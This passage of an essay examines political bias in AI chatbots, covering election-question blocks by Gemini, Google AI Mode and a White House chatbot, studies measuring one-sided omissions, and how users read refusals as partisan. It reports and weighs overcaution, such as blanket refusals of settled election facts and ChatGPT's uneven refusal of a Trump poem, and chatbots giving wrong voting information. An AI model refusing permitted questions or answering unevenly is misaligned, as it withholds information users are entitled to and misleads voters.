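Nesting's explanations account well for two people getting different replies on the same morning, but less well for refusals beginning partway through the launch event. Stored answers can spread a refusal only after the model has produced one, and chance matters only if the model was instructed to avoid politics. The recurring phrase "political commentary" suggests that it was. The instruction may have been there from the start, with reporters asking more borderline questions as the day went on, or somebody may have tightened it after seeing the first answers.

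The inflation answer is weak evidence against a deliberate effort to protect Trump, since the chatbot still contradicted him on a subject he cares about. It is also consistent with a hastily written rule that covered elections but not the economy.

On launch day, CNN's Daniel Dale asked the White House about the chatbot contradicting the president. The White House replied that the site would "continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information", as Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reported. That statement came before the refusals, so it was not a response to them. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails. The headline on Weissert's story said the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the story itself describes only the change in its replies.

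Bode (2026) reports in *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election* that the chatbot was still naming Biden as the winner four weeks later. So the refusals did not become lasting policy, at least on that question, but their cause remains unknown.

### Google's restrictions, from 2023 to the midterms

Google announced its limits on US election questions in December 2023. By March 2024 the limits were in force in the US and had begun in India. Google planned to extend them to every major country holding an election, TechCrunch reported. Gemini then answered questions about the contest between Biden and Trump with "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and a suggestion to try Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Google said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", Field reported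 in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*.

The block stayed in place after the 2024 election. Gemini kept declining political questions after rival companies had eased their limits, and it had trouble naming the current US leaders, according to AIChief.

By June 2026 Google had changed course, at least in the US. In a quick test, Bernard (2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*) found that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, answered election questions, while ordinary search results still left out AI-written text on elections. In September Google promised polling locations, registration deadlines and live results in AI Mode and the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

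Brazilians were due to vote in October, but in September Gemini was still blocking questions about their candidates and election calendar. Google told the Brazilian press that it had adopted the measure globally to avoid spreading outdated or false information, according to Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with what Google was offering Americans the same week. One possible reason for the difference is that in the US, Google got official voting data from Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects it from election officials.

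The US block was therefore gone by the midterms on 3 November 2026, and Google's September statement gives no date for restoring it. Gemini probably still answers American election questions. Elsewhere, whether it answers is likely to depend on the country.

Less than a week before the midterms, AI Mode produced a deflection that looked far more partisan than the old block. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's official results. Google, quoted in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026), said that AI Mode checks its election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones, and that there was a "technical gap" for 2020. Google said the 2022 Senate races had the same problem.

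Some of the evidence supports Google. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, pointed out that a user had been refused an answer about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for reelection. AI Mode also deflected when Molloy asked whether Trump had won in 2020, a response that does not flatter him. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that the Gemini app had named Biden as the winner all along. If Google had wanted to hide the result, it would presumably have hidden it in both products.

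Google did not explain why AI Mode answered people who connected through Canada, Taiwan, France or Russia. The check may have run only for users in the US, so its failure would not have affected anyone elsewhere. A deliberate block for American users would produce the same pattern. Molloy's best guess is that the check broke and AI Mode deflected when it couldn't confirm an answer. By the evening of 28 October, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

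### What the companies did in the 2026 midterms

None of the four companies below announced a general block on US election questions for the midterms. Most tried to supply better information instead. The details come from OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Anthropic's April update and the Google and Microsoft statements already described.

| Company | Voting information | Results | Limits on political use |
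|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data inside ChatGPT, with links to official sources | Live Associated Press counts | No mass-produced campaign messages, no political adverts |
| Anthropic | Claude's own answers, plus a banner pointing to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service | Web search | No deceptive campaigns or false voting information |
| Google | Official and Democracy Works data in Search and AI Mode, with the Gemini app to follow | Live Associated Press counts | Rules for YouTube and for political advertisers |
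| Microsoft | No new statement by June 2026 | No new statement by June 2026 | No new statement by June 2026 |

Microsoft had evidently relaxed Copilot's 2024 block by October, when it answered testers' voting questions. Musk's company xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot, Grok, would readily endorse candidates, according to press reports that Bernard cites.

The companies were under pressure from both parties to avoid mistakes. In May, a Republican and a Democrat in the House gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would prevent biased or inaccurate election answers, MeriTalk reported.

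To test for both needless refusals and harmful help, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful election requests, such as producing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. An assistant that refused every election request would fail half of this test. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In a separate test, Opus searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms and Sonnet did so for 95%.

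But chatbots that do answer can still be wrong. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and McQue reported the October results. The chatbots gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 13.9% of questions about how to vote, and 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

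For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often relied on websites whose wrong information also appeared to come from AI. The partnerships with suppliers of official data did not prevent these errors.

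### Whether blocks do more good than harm

Errors like these are the best argument for a block. About 20 million American adults were using chatbots for election information in October, by the Pew survey's estimate. If each asked one question about how to vote and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, that would be roughly 1.2 million potentially misleading answers. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since people use some chatbots far more than others and many never ask about voting procedures. But someone who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer can lose their vote, and nobody can correct that afterwards.

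In the same test, 86.1% of answers were neither outdated nor inaccurate, so a complete block would also have withheld about fifteen sound answers for every one that could mislead. Whether a block is worthwhile depends on what people do next, because it helps those who follow a link to a county election office but not those who give up or try a worse chatbot. Natalie Kerby of AI Forensics told WIRED in December 2023 that Copilot sometimes did not answer even simple questions, such as when an election would take place, according to Windows Central's *Unverified election claims from Microsoft's AI Chatbot ignite debate*.

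Voters also lose help they value. The New Republic describes a man in Baltimore who said that researching his ballot took one hour with Claude summarising the candidates, down from about 20 hours for his previous ballot.

The second argument for blocks is that silence treats candidates alike. This is a good argument for questions such as "Who should I vote for?", because they have no settled answer and an assistant that recommended candidates to millions of people could influence an election. But the block has to cover everyone. Alexa would have looked fairer with no overrides than with overrides for two politicians out of three.

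Deflecting questions about both sides is much harder to defend when the questions have settled answers. When Molloy asked AI Mode whether Biden won in 2020 and whether Trump did, it deflected both questions. The treatment was equal, but the correct answers were yes for Biden and no for Trump, and withholding them helps whoever disputes the result. Trump has said for six years that he won. A deflection may keep a voter who half believes him from learning otherwise, but it has little effect on a voter who already knows that Biden won.

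AI Mode said nothing false and pointed users to official results that name Biden, which limits the damage but doesn't give a reason for the deflection. Companies block election questions because models make mistakes about facts that are recent, local or still changing, and the 2020 result is none of those. Blocks make the most sense for recommendations, and for voting rules where the assistant has no reliable data, but an assistant should answer questions about certified results.

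A block that narrow is difficult to build. Google tried something similar in AI Mode, with a check that let confirmed results through, but one missing year made the product appear to side with Trump. The cruder block from 2024 would probably have declined to name the winner in any of the three years, which is less useful but much harder to mistake for support of a candidate.

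## What political answers leave out

An assistant that answers the question can still favour one side through what it leaves out, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

Suppose a user asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage, and the assistant replies that a rise would increase the pay of the poorest workers, reduce staff turnover and put more money into local shops. All three claims may be correct, but the answer leaves out the argument that some employers may hire fewer people. It may also leave out a relevant fact, such as that some restaurants closed after a neighbouring city raised its minimum wage, and it may rely entirely on trade union reports. Someone could write an equally accurate answer for the other side using only what this one omits.

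### Selection and wording in the news

Media researchers have studied this problem in newspapers and television for decades. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selection bias, in which topics, events and perspectives an outlet covers, from framing bias, in how it presents them. Framing includes the choice of details and background as well as wording and tone, so an outlet can omit things at either stage.

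Their example of selection is the ten front-page articles that The New York Times ran about Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. The subject was newsworthy and every article could have been accurate, but the paper chose that issue over all the others. According to agenda-setting theory, such choices influence which issues people think about, even if they don't change people's opinions on those issues.

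Left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets may choose more similar stories than many people assume. For *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao had 749 people classify 10,502 political articles that 15 American outlets published in 2013. The researchers found little evidence that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets chose different stories, except about political scandals. The outlets showed their politics mainly by criticising one party more than the other. However, Haider and colleagues found that in 2024 Breitbart, and to a lesser extent Fox News, gave far more coverage to immigration policy than CNN or The Guardian did. The two studies used different methods and outlets, so they don't show whether American media grew more divided between 2013 and 2024.

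The best evidence that one-sided selection affects opinions comes from an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, most of them strongly conservative, and offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks before the 2020 election, according to Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022). This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers checked that participants were watching by quizzing them on the programmes, and the average score was 12.4 out of 15, Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

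Compared with viewers who weren't made the offer, the CNN group became 13 points less likely to believe that many more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won. They also became 11 points less likely to say that containing violent protesters mattered more than the coronavirus, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", but their voting choices did not change. Two months later, most had returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

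Broockman and Kalla attribute the results to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports or ignores information depending on whether it helps the network's side. They found that Fox said little about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic, while CNN said little about his success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

CNN's tone also differed from Fox's, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from facts that Fox had left out. But *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in the Journal of Politics in 2025, reports that the viewers' attitudes moderated on the issues that CNN covered. One would expect this if new information mattered. The CNN group did not come to like CNN any better, which suggests that even committed partisans can learn from a source they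 distrust.

Chatbot users usually pick the topic, so agenda-setting matters less than it does on television, and omissions within the answer matter more. The main exception is when someone asks a chatbot for the news.

### Which news outlets chatbots show

For *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked three models with web access for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They repeated the requests on seven days in May 2025 and compared the results with Google News. They used political lean ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

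| System | Different outlets per topic | Lean compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | More right-leaning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | More right-leaning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | Slightly more left-leaning |
| Google News | 19.8 | n/a |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude both showed users significantly fewer outlets than Google News did. Gemini also showed fewer, but the difference could have been due to chance. Claude stood out for sending people to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Civil Liberties Union. That gives users the original documents, but no journalist to point out what a government has left out of its announcement.

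The right-leaning results are surprising because most tests of what models write find a lean to the left. One reason may be that the baseline is Google News. Minici and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found a left-leaning bias in Google's results, so a model could be to the right of Google News and still be near the centre. A model could also link to conservative newspapers but write an answer that favours liberal arguments.

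GPT-4o-mini ranked outlets that had partnerships with OpenAI higher than the other systems did, and gave them more of the available places. Minici and colleagues suggest that the commercial deals may affect how prominently outlets appear. Alternatively, OpenAI's search tool may have had better access to its partners' pages. In either case, the selection depended partly on something other than the news, and users could not have known this from the list of links.

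Unlike the refusals that varied with a user's apparent politics, these selections hardly changed when the researchers described the user as left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, old or young. But all three models are now old, and the audit covered only English-language requests from the United States.

A model that summarises each source faithfully can still give a one-sided answer if the set of sources is one-sided. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes balancing the retrieved documents first, then warning the model that they may still be lopsided and that a longer or more forceful document isn't necessarily right. Balancing comes first because the model has to answer from those documents alone. If none of them contains the case against a minimum wage, the model can't include it, even when told to weigh both sides.

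### Counting the arguments on each side

One way to measure omission is to list the main arguments on each side of a question and calculate the share of each list that the answer mentions. The difference between the two shares measures how much more fully the answer covers one side. OpenAI's "asymmetric coverage" score is also meant to detect this imbalance.

Suppose an auditor lists ten arguments against requiring photo ID to vote and ten in favour. An assistant's answer mentions seven of the arguments against and three of those in favour. The gap between the two shares is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which looks like a serious tilt.

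Suppose a second auditor thinks half the arguments in favour are weak and keeps only the five strongest. The answer mentions three of those five, a share of 0.6, so the gap falls to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 even though the answer has not changed.

The first list is just as easy to change. If three of the seven arguments that the answer mentions are about the fee for an ID, the journey to get one and the time off work, an auditor could merge them into a single argument about the burden of getting an ID. The answer would then mention five of the eight arguments on that list, a share of 0.625. With the shortened list of arguments in favour, the gap falls to 0.025. An auditor could therefore make a large measured bias almost disappear without making any dishonest choices.

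The result therefore depends on who writes the list. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used a list that a professional debater had condensed from arguments written by members of the public. It has up to seven points for each side of 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks that take other approaches. OvertonBench relies on people's judgments, and PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions. A debater may miss what ordinary people care about, while a crowd may repeat popular arguments and miss good ones. Each side could also write its own list, which would at least stop an auditor from deciding what the other side's best arguments are.

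A high share can also be misleading, because an assistant could mention every listed argument by mentioning everything it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in the answer that appear on the list. If an answer makes 20 points, including all ten on the list, its coverage is perfect but its validity is 0.5. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench's coverage score and political neutrality, so wider coverage does not guarantee a neutral answer.

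Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4, their 28 questions, both with no length limit and with limits from 50 to 1,000 words. A grader model then marked each point on the list as asserted, raised only to be dismissed, or missing. Dismissals need their own category because an answer like "some people claim this deters crime, but they are wrong" mentions an argument without supporting it.

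Even with 1,000 words available, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the points on average. Omitting two-fifths of a list is therefore normal, and only a difference between the sides suggests a tilt. All eight models asserted more of the libertarian points than the authoritarian ones on social questions, and more of the left-wing points than the right-wing ones on economic questions. The economic lists contained 41 left-wing points and 36 right-wing ones, so even a model that treated every point alike would have shown a small leftward tilt. After allowing for that, Grok 4 was the only model without a leftward tilt on economics.

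The arguments that came first in the answers tended to lean the same way. The first argument was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social questions and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic ones. The economic results come from only nine questions. The researchers also did not judge whether the arguments were sound, so a model that omitted bad arguments would get the same score as one that omitted good ones.

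### The Washington Post test

Length limits strongly affected which points models included in that study. For a typical model, only about a fifth of the listed points appeared in at least half its answers at every length limit, from 50 to 200 words. A very short answer forces a model to choose which points to include, and The Washington Post limited answers to just 30 words in its own test in June 2026.

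Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models 30 questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. The instructions set a word limit and told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not "give the essay a title". A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked each question five times, had a grader model score the repeats, and found the results fairly stable.

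OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in a single answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built with "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers.

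OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested that objection by repeating the experiment on two of the models and removing the restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
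|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeat with no instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without questions on fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The word limit mattered, but the post's author suspects that the word "essay" did too, by encouraging the models to argue for one side, as students often do. However, the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

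The repeat weakens the Post's finding about omission much more than it weakens the finding that models lean left. On the questions in the table's last row, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still showed some preference for the left, but most of those answers also gave the right's arguments proper consideration. The Post's scoring would have counted a model as balanced if it always presented both sides, even if it also always recommended the left's policy.

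Gemini fitted both sides' views into 30 words, so the limit did not force the other models to leave one out. When they did, they nearly always left out the right's. These omissions matter to people who ask for a quick answer or listen to one on a smart speaker, but they are weak evidence about the longer answers that chatbots usually give.

### When leaving something out is correct

When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model that gave an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. Few people would want this answer, but it counted towards Gemini's near-perfect score because the test gives credit for including both sides.

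The main objection to measuring omission is that some omissions are correct. Giving equal room to a well-supported claim and a refuted one is called false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) illustrates it with a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. According to the paper, balance is appropriate for opinions but not for facts such as where someone was born.

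The objection changes the result in the photo ID example. Suppose four of the ten arguments in favour rest on claims about fraud that investigators have refuted, and the answer mentions none of those four. If the auditor removes them, the answer mentions three of the remaining six, a share of 0.5. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so half of the apparent bias came from leaving out arguments based on refuted claims.

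An assistant could instead mention a refuted claim and explain what is wrong with it. This helps users who have already heard the claim and would otherwise assume the assistant was hiding it. But *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research showing that false claims can sway an audience even when accompanied by a fact-check, so users who have never heard the claim may be better off not hearing it.

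People can also use the charge of false balance to avoid fair criticism. When Kalla told CNN's Brian Stelter that CNN filtered its coverage too, and that Fox had covered Israel's agreements with Arab states about 15 times as much, Stelter accused him of "both-sides-ism", CJR reported. Kalla's figure was about stories that CNN had barely covered but nobody had refuted. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) sensibly treats false balance as a separate kind of bias from false consensus, in which a writer presents a partisan view as universally accepted.

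Auditors therefore need a way to tell open disputes from settled ones, and the simplest is to separate values from facts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reserves the full range of reasonable answers for questions with no single established correct one. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, similarly chose questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came closest to high and equal approval, and the two sides' average ratings of them differed by less than 5%. On questions of value, then, people on both sides can accept a balanced answer.

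Most political questions mix facts and values. Supporters of a carbon tax may say that the harm from emissions is a fact and needs no rebuttal. Opponents may reply that any estimate of the harm depends on how much weight it gives to people who will be alive in a century, which is a question of values.

Another test is expert consensus. The Decoder objects to the Post's scoring because some of the right-leaning positions the Post looked for conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes a similar argument about tariffs. Ample evidence shows that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so an assistant that is sceptical of tariffs did not move left when the party changed its mind. Conservatives who distrust universities and public health agencies will object that this test lets institutions they see as partisan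 decide what is settled. Their narrower and stronger objection is that economists can estimate what a tariff costs but have no special authority on whether saving a steel town is worth it.

The same post uses public opinion to identify fringe questions. It counts a dispute as live only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This test removed the question about conquest and, judging by the number of answers left, about ten others. It is easy to apply and doesn't rely on experts, but it has a weakness that liberals are likely to point out. If a politician persuades enough supporters of something false, it becomes a live dispute and the assistant has to argue for it.

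Conservatives could object that the result depends on the question's wording. In one question, the Post asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many people who want elected officials to have some say over public universities would hesitate to choose the first option, so the wording could make a common view look like a fringe one.

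Each of these tests works better on one part of a question than on the whole. Polls are a reasonable guide to which values people disagree about, and expert consensus is a much better guide to facts. An assistant asked about tariffs could report the evidence that they do economic harm, without inventing an equally strong case against it, and then give both sides on whether protecting an industry justifies that harm. Anyone auditing that answer should list factual claims separately from arguments about values, and publish the list along with any items they removed.

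## How people infer a political view from a refusal

Most users who decide that an assistant is partisan do so after seeing one reply, or somebody else's screenshot, without testing it further. For example, a user who asks for an essay in favour of photo ID at polling stations and gets "I can't help with that" may come away with a firm opinion of the company's politics.

### Why silence carries information

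The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people expect each other to give as much information as a conversation requires. When a speaker who could say more says too little, listeners look for a reason. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student and knows what the reader needs, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

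Chatbot users can reason in the same way. An assistant that has just written a fluent essay on cycle helmets could obviously write one on photo ID, so a user who gets a refusal looks for an explanation other than inability, and political dislike is an easy one to think of.

Economists reach a similar conclusion by assuming that people act in their own interest. In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume a quality of 50, so sellers above 50 gain by disclosing. Buyers then assume that silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers assume that any silent seller has a bad product.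 By this logic, a company whose assistant won't answer a political question is hiding an answer that the user would dislike.

### Where the reasoning fails for a chatbot

In Grice's account, a listener assumes that the speaker understood the question, could have answered it and chose not to. If a filter sent the stock reply, the model may never have processed the question, and nobody decided how to respond to that particular user. Grice also accepted that speakers can opt out openly by saying that their lips are sealed. Listeners then learn little more than that the speaker is unwilling to talk. "I do not provide political commentary" is an attempt to opt out in this way, and it is believable only if the assistant gives the same reply to everyone.

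The disclosure argument works only if the silent party has something to hide, and an assistant may have no stable position. In April 2023, Brookings' *The politics of AI* gave ChatGPT pairs of opposite statements and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". On many issues its answers were consistent and left-leaning. But it answered "Not support" both when told that a universal basic income would be good policy and when told that it would be bad policy, and it did the same with opposite claims about "stand your ground" gun laws. Anyone who tried only one statement from either pair would have attributed to ChatGPT a view that its other answer contradicted.

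The argument also requires everyone to want the same thing. All buyers prefer higher quality, so a seller with a good product has a strong reason to say so. But a company with customers in both parties would annoy some of them whichever side its assistant took, so it has a reason to keep the assistant quiet whatever its staff believe. People can reasonably infer from that silence that the company fears controversy, but they can infer little about its politics.

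When an assistant refuses to write an essay for one side of an issue but writes one for the other, fear of controversy cannot explain the difference. Deliberate bias can explain it, and so can safety training, as the experiments on refusal triggers suggest.

### How people judge those who won't take sides

Psychologists have studied what people infer when a human speaker declines to take a political side. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. In one, 301 people read about a public figure, such as a judge asked about abortion, who told an audience that the issue was too complex to take a side. Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative, although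 the speaker used the same words with both audiences.

Staying silent also made the speaker seem less trustworthy. In another experiment, a businessman considering a run for office answered a question about football players who kneel during the national anthem. Participants who shared the audience's opinion rated his trustworthiness 5.01 out of 7 when he openly disagreed with them but 3.25 when he declined to take a side, apparently because they suspected him of hiding his views.

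Speakers escaped this distrust if they seemed genuinely undecided or had no reason to manage their image, though that may not happen often. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes eleven newer studies in which people were sceptical of those who claimed to be neutral on controversial issues. Gabrielle Adams, one of the lead researchers, said that people consider someone who claims neutrality about as immoral as someone with the opposing view.

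These experiments were about people, and users may judge software differently. If the results do carry over, each user would tend to guess that the assistant disagrees with them, because that user is its whole audience. Reputation also matters. Silver and Shaw showed students a real clip of the Kansas City Chiefs' owner avoiding a question about kneeling. Students who thought his fans were mostly liberal guessed that he was slightly conservative (+0.24), while those who thought the fans were conservative placed him almost exactly in the middle (−0.04). Silver and Shaw suspect that the students already assumed wealthy team owners were conservative. Similarly, a conservative who already believes AI companies are liberal would probably take a refusal as confirmation, while a liberal might be unsure what the refusal implies.

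### How much one pair of replies shows

A user who tries both versions of a request has better evidence of bias than a user who tries only one. If a neutral assistant refuses 5% of each side's requests at random, it will refuse side A's version of a mirrored pair and grant side B's in 4.75% of pairs (0.05 × 0.95). An assistant biased against A, meaning one that treats A worse whether or not anyone intended it to, might do this in 30% of pairs, or about six times as often.

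A user who considers the two kinds of assistant equally likely tries one pair, and the assistant refuses only A's version. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is biased is now 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.0475), or about 86%. A user who initially put that probability at 10% should raise it to 41%, and one who put it at 90% should raise it to 98%. Two reasonable people could therefore see the same pair of replies and still disagree about whether the assistant is probably biased.

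Suppose the pair comes from a screenshot that somebody picked from a thousand users' attempts. A neutral assistant would refuse only A's version in about 48 of those attempts, and the chance that it would never do so is less than one in a billion billion. A biased assistant would also be practically certain to produce such a pair, so someone who thought the assistant equally likely to be biased or neutral before seeing the screenshot should still think so afterward.

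| Attempts behind the screenshot | Chance of at least one such pair, neutral assistant | Chance of at least one such pair, biased assistant | Probability of bias, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75% | 30% | 86% |
| 10 | 39% | 97% | 72% |
| 50 | 91% | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

People who see a screenshot online rarely know which row applies. Counting all thousand results would show them, because a biased assistant would produce about 300 such pairs instead of 48. A neutral assistant would also refuse only B's version about 48 times, but nobody will see those refusals if only A's supporters post their results.

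If other people send the same prompts and get the same result, they can rule out a fluke in a single reply. But the assistant may always refuse that particular wording for a reason unrelated to politics. Users who try hundreds of prompts will find a few like that and share those.

### The Trump and Biden poems

The first famous screenshot of this kind appeared about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users found that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reports that one tweet about the two replies got 29 million views and that Elon Musk responded, "It is a serious concern".

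Several news organisations reproduced the refusal. The managing editor of AllSides, which rates the political leanings of news outlets, got the same refusal on the first attempt with a new account on 31 January 2023, according to AllSides' *Biased AI?*. The fact-checking site Snopes confirmed it the same day, and Fox News Digital also reproduced it, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*.

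ChatGPT gave different reasons for refusing. It told AllSides that it was not appropriate to glorify people "associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements". The Daily Beast reported that, in a refusal the Fox host Laura Ingraham showed on air, ChatGPT said it had no capacity for opinions or feelings about specific people. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) reports a third version, in which ChatGPT said it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content. These correspond roughly to three of the reasons for refusing that Li and colleagues list: the wrongness of the request, a lack of ability and the company's rules. The Biden poem contradicted the second and third reasons. The first was a judgment about Trump, so readers who saw that version could infer a political view from the stated reason as well as from the refusal itself.

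Conservatives suspected that OpenAI's employees had made ChatGPT avoid Trump on purpose. The commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that "someone has their thumb on the scale". People at OpenAI, who had an interest in denying this, said that the company had never created a rule or any training to avoid Trump, and that its researchers had already noticed a category of "refusals" that should have been answers. Semafor suggested that the people who rated ChatGPT's replies had marked down inflammatory ones, and that the model had connected Trump's name with the abuse that surrounds it online. That explanation fits what researchers later found about refusal triggers and The Daily Beast's report that some users got a Trump poem just by rewording the request.

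Brookings got the same uneven result in mid-April 2023, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump as well. Brookings found a subtler difference when it asked whether Biden and Trump were each a good president. Both answers began by claiming neutrality, but only the one about Biden went on to list notable accomplishments.

The refusal recurred in so many repeat tests over ten weeks that it was clearly not a fluke, and ChatGPT did treat this pair of requests unevenly. That doesn't show how it treated conservatives in general. AllSides tried a few other public figures and still found it hard to tell what ChatGPT would refuse. As with the America.gov refusals in 2026, no public evidence shows that anyone intended to favour one side.

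Critics now draw the same inference from omissions. In 2026, Fox News reported that Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, had made crude comments on Reddit and appeared to mock a wounded soldier. When Fox News asked chatbots for the latest major developments involving Platner, Gemini mentioned his "past online footprint" without giving details. ChatGPT mentioned the Reddit posts but focused on Republicans' use of them in attack adverts, and Claude left out the recent controversies. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, said that AI should not be "a weapon used to advance a narrow political agenda". Google replied that Gemini is designed to give neutral responses. Fox News didn't describe asking about a Republican with a similar scandal, so its test can't show whether the chatbots protect Democrats or are generally vague about recent scandals.

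### The slant that readers see in answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured perceived slant by asking readers. They put 30 political questions, which The Washington Post later reused, to 24 models. Then 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments comparing pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

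*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and those of Musk's xAI had the second largest. The average slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

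Readers saw one answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning. The answer was that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, but it also openly took a side, so readers may have been reacting to that rather than to the omissions.

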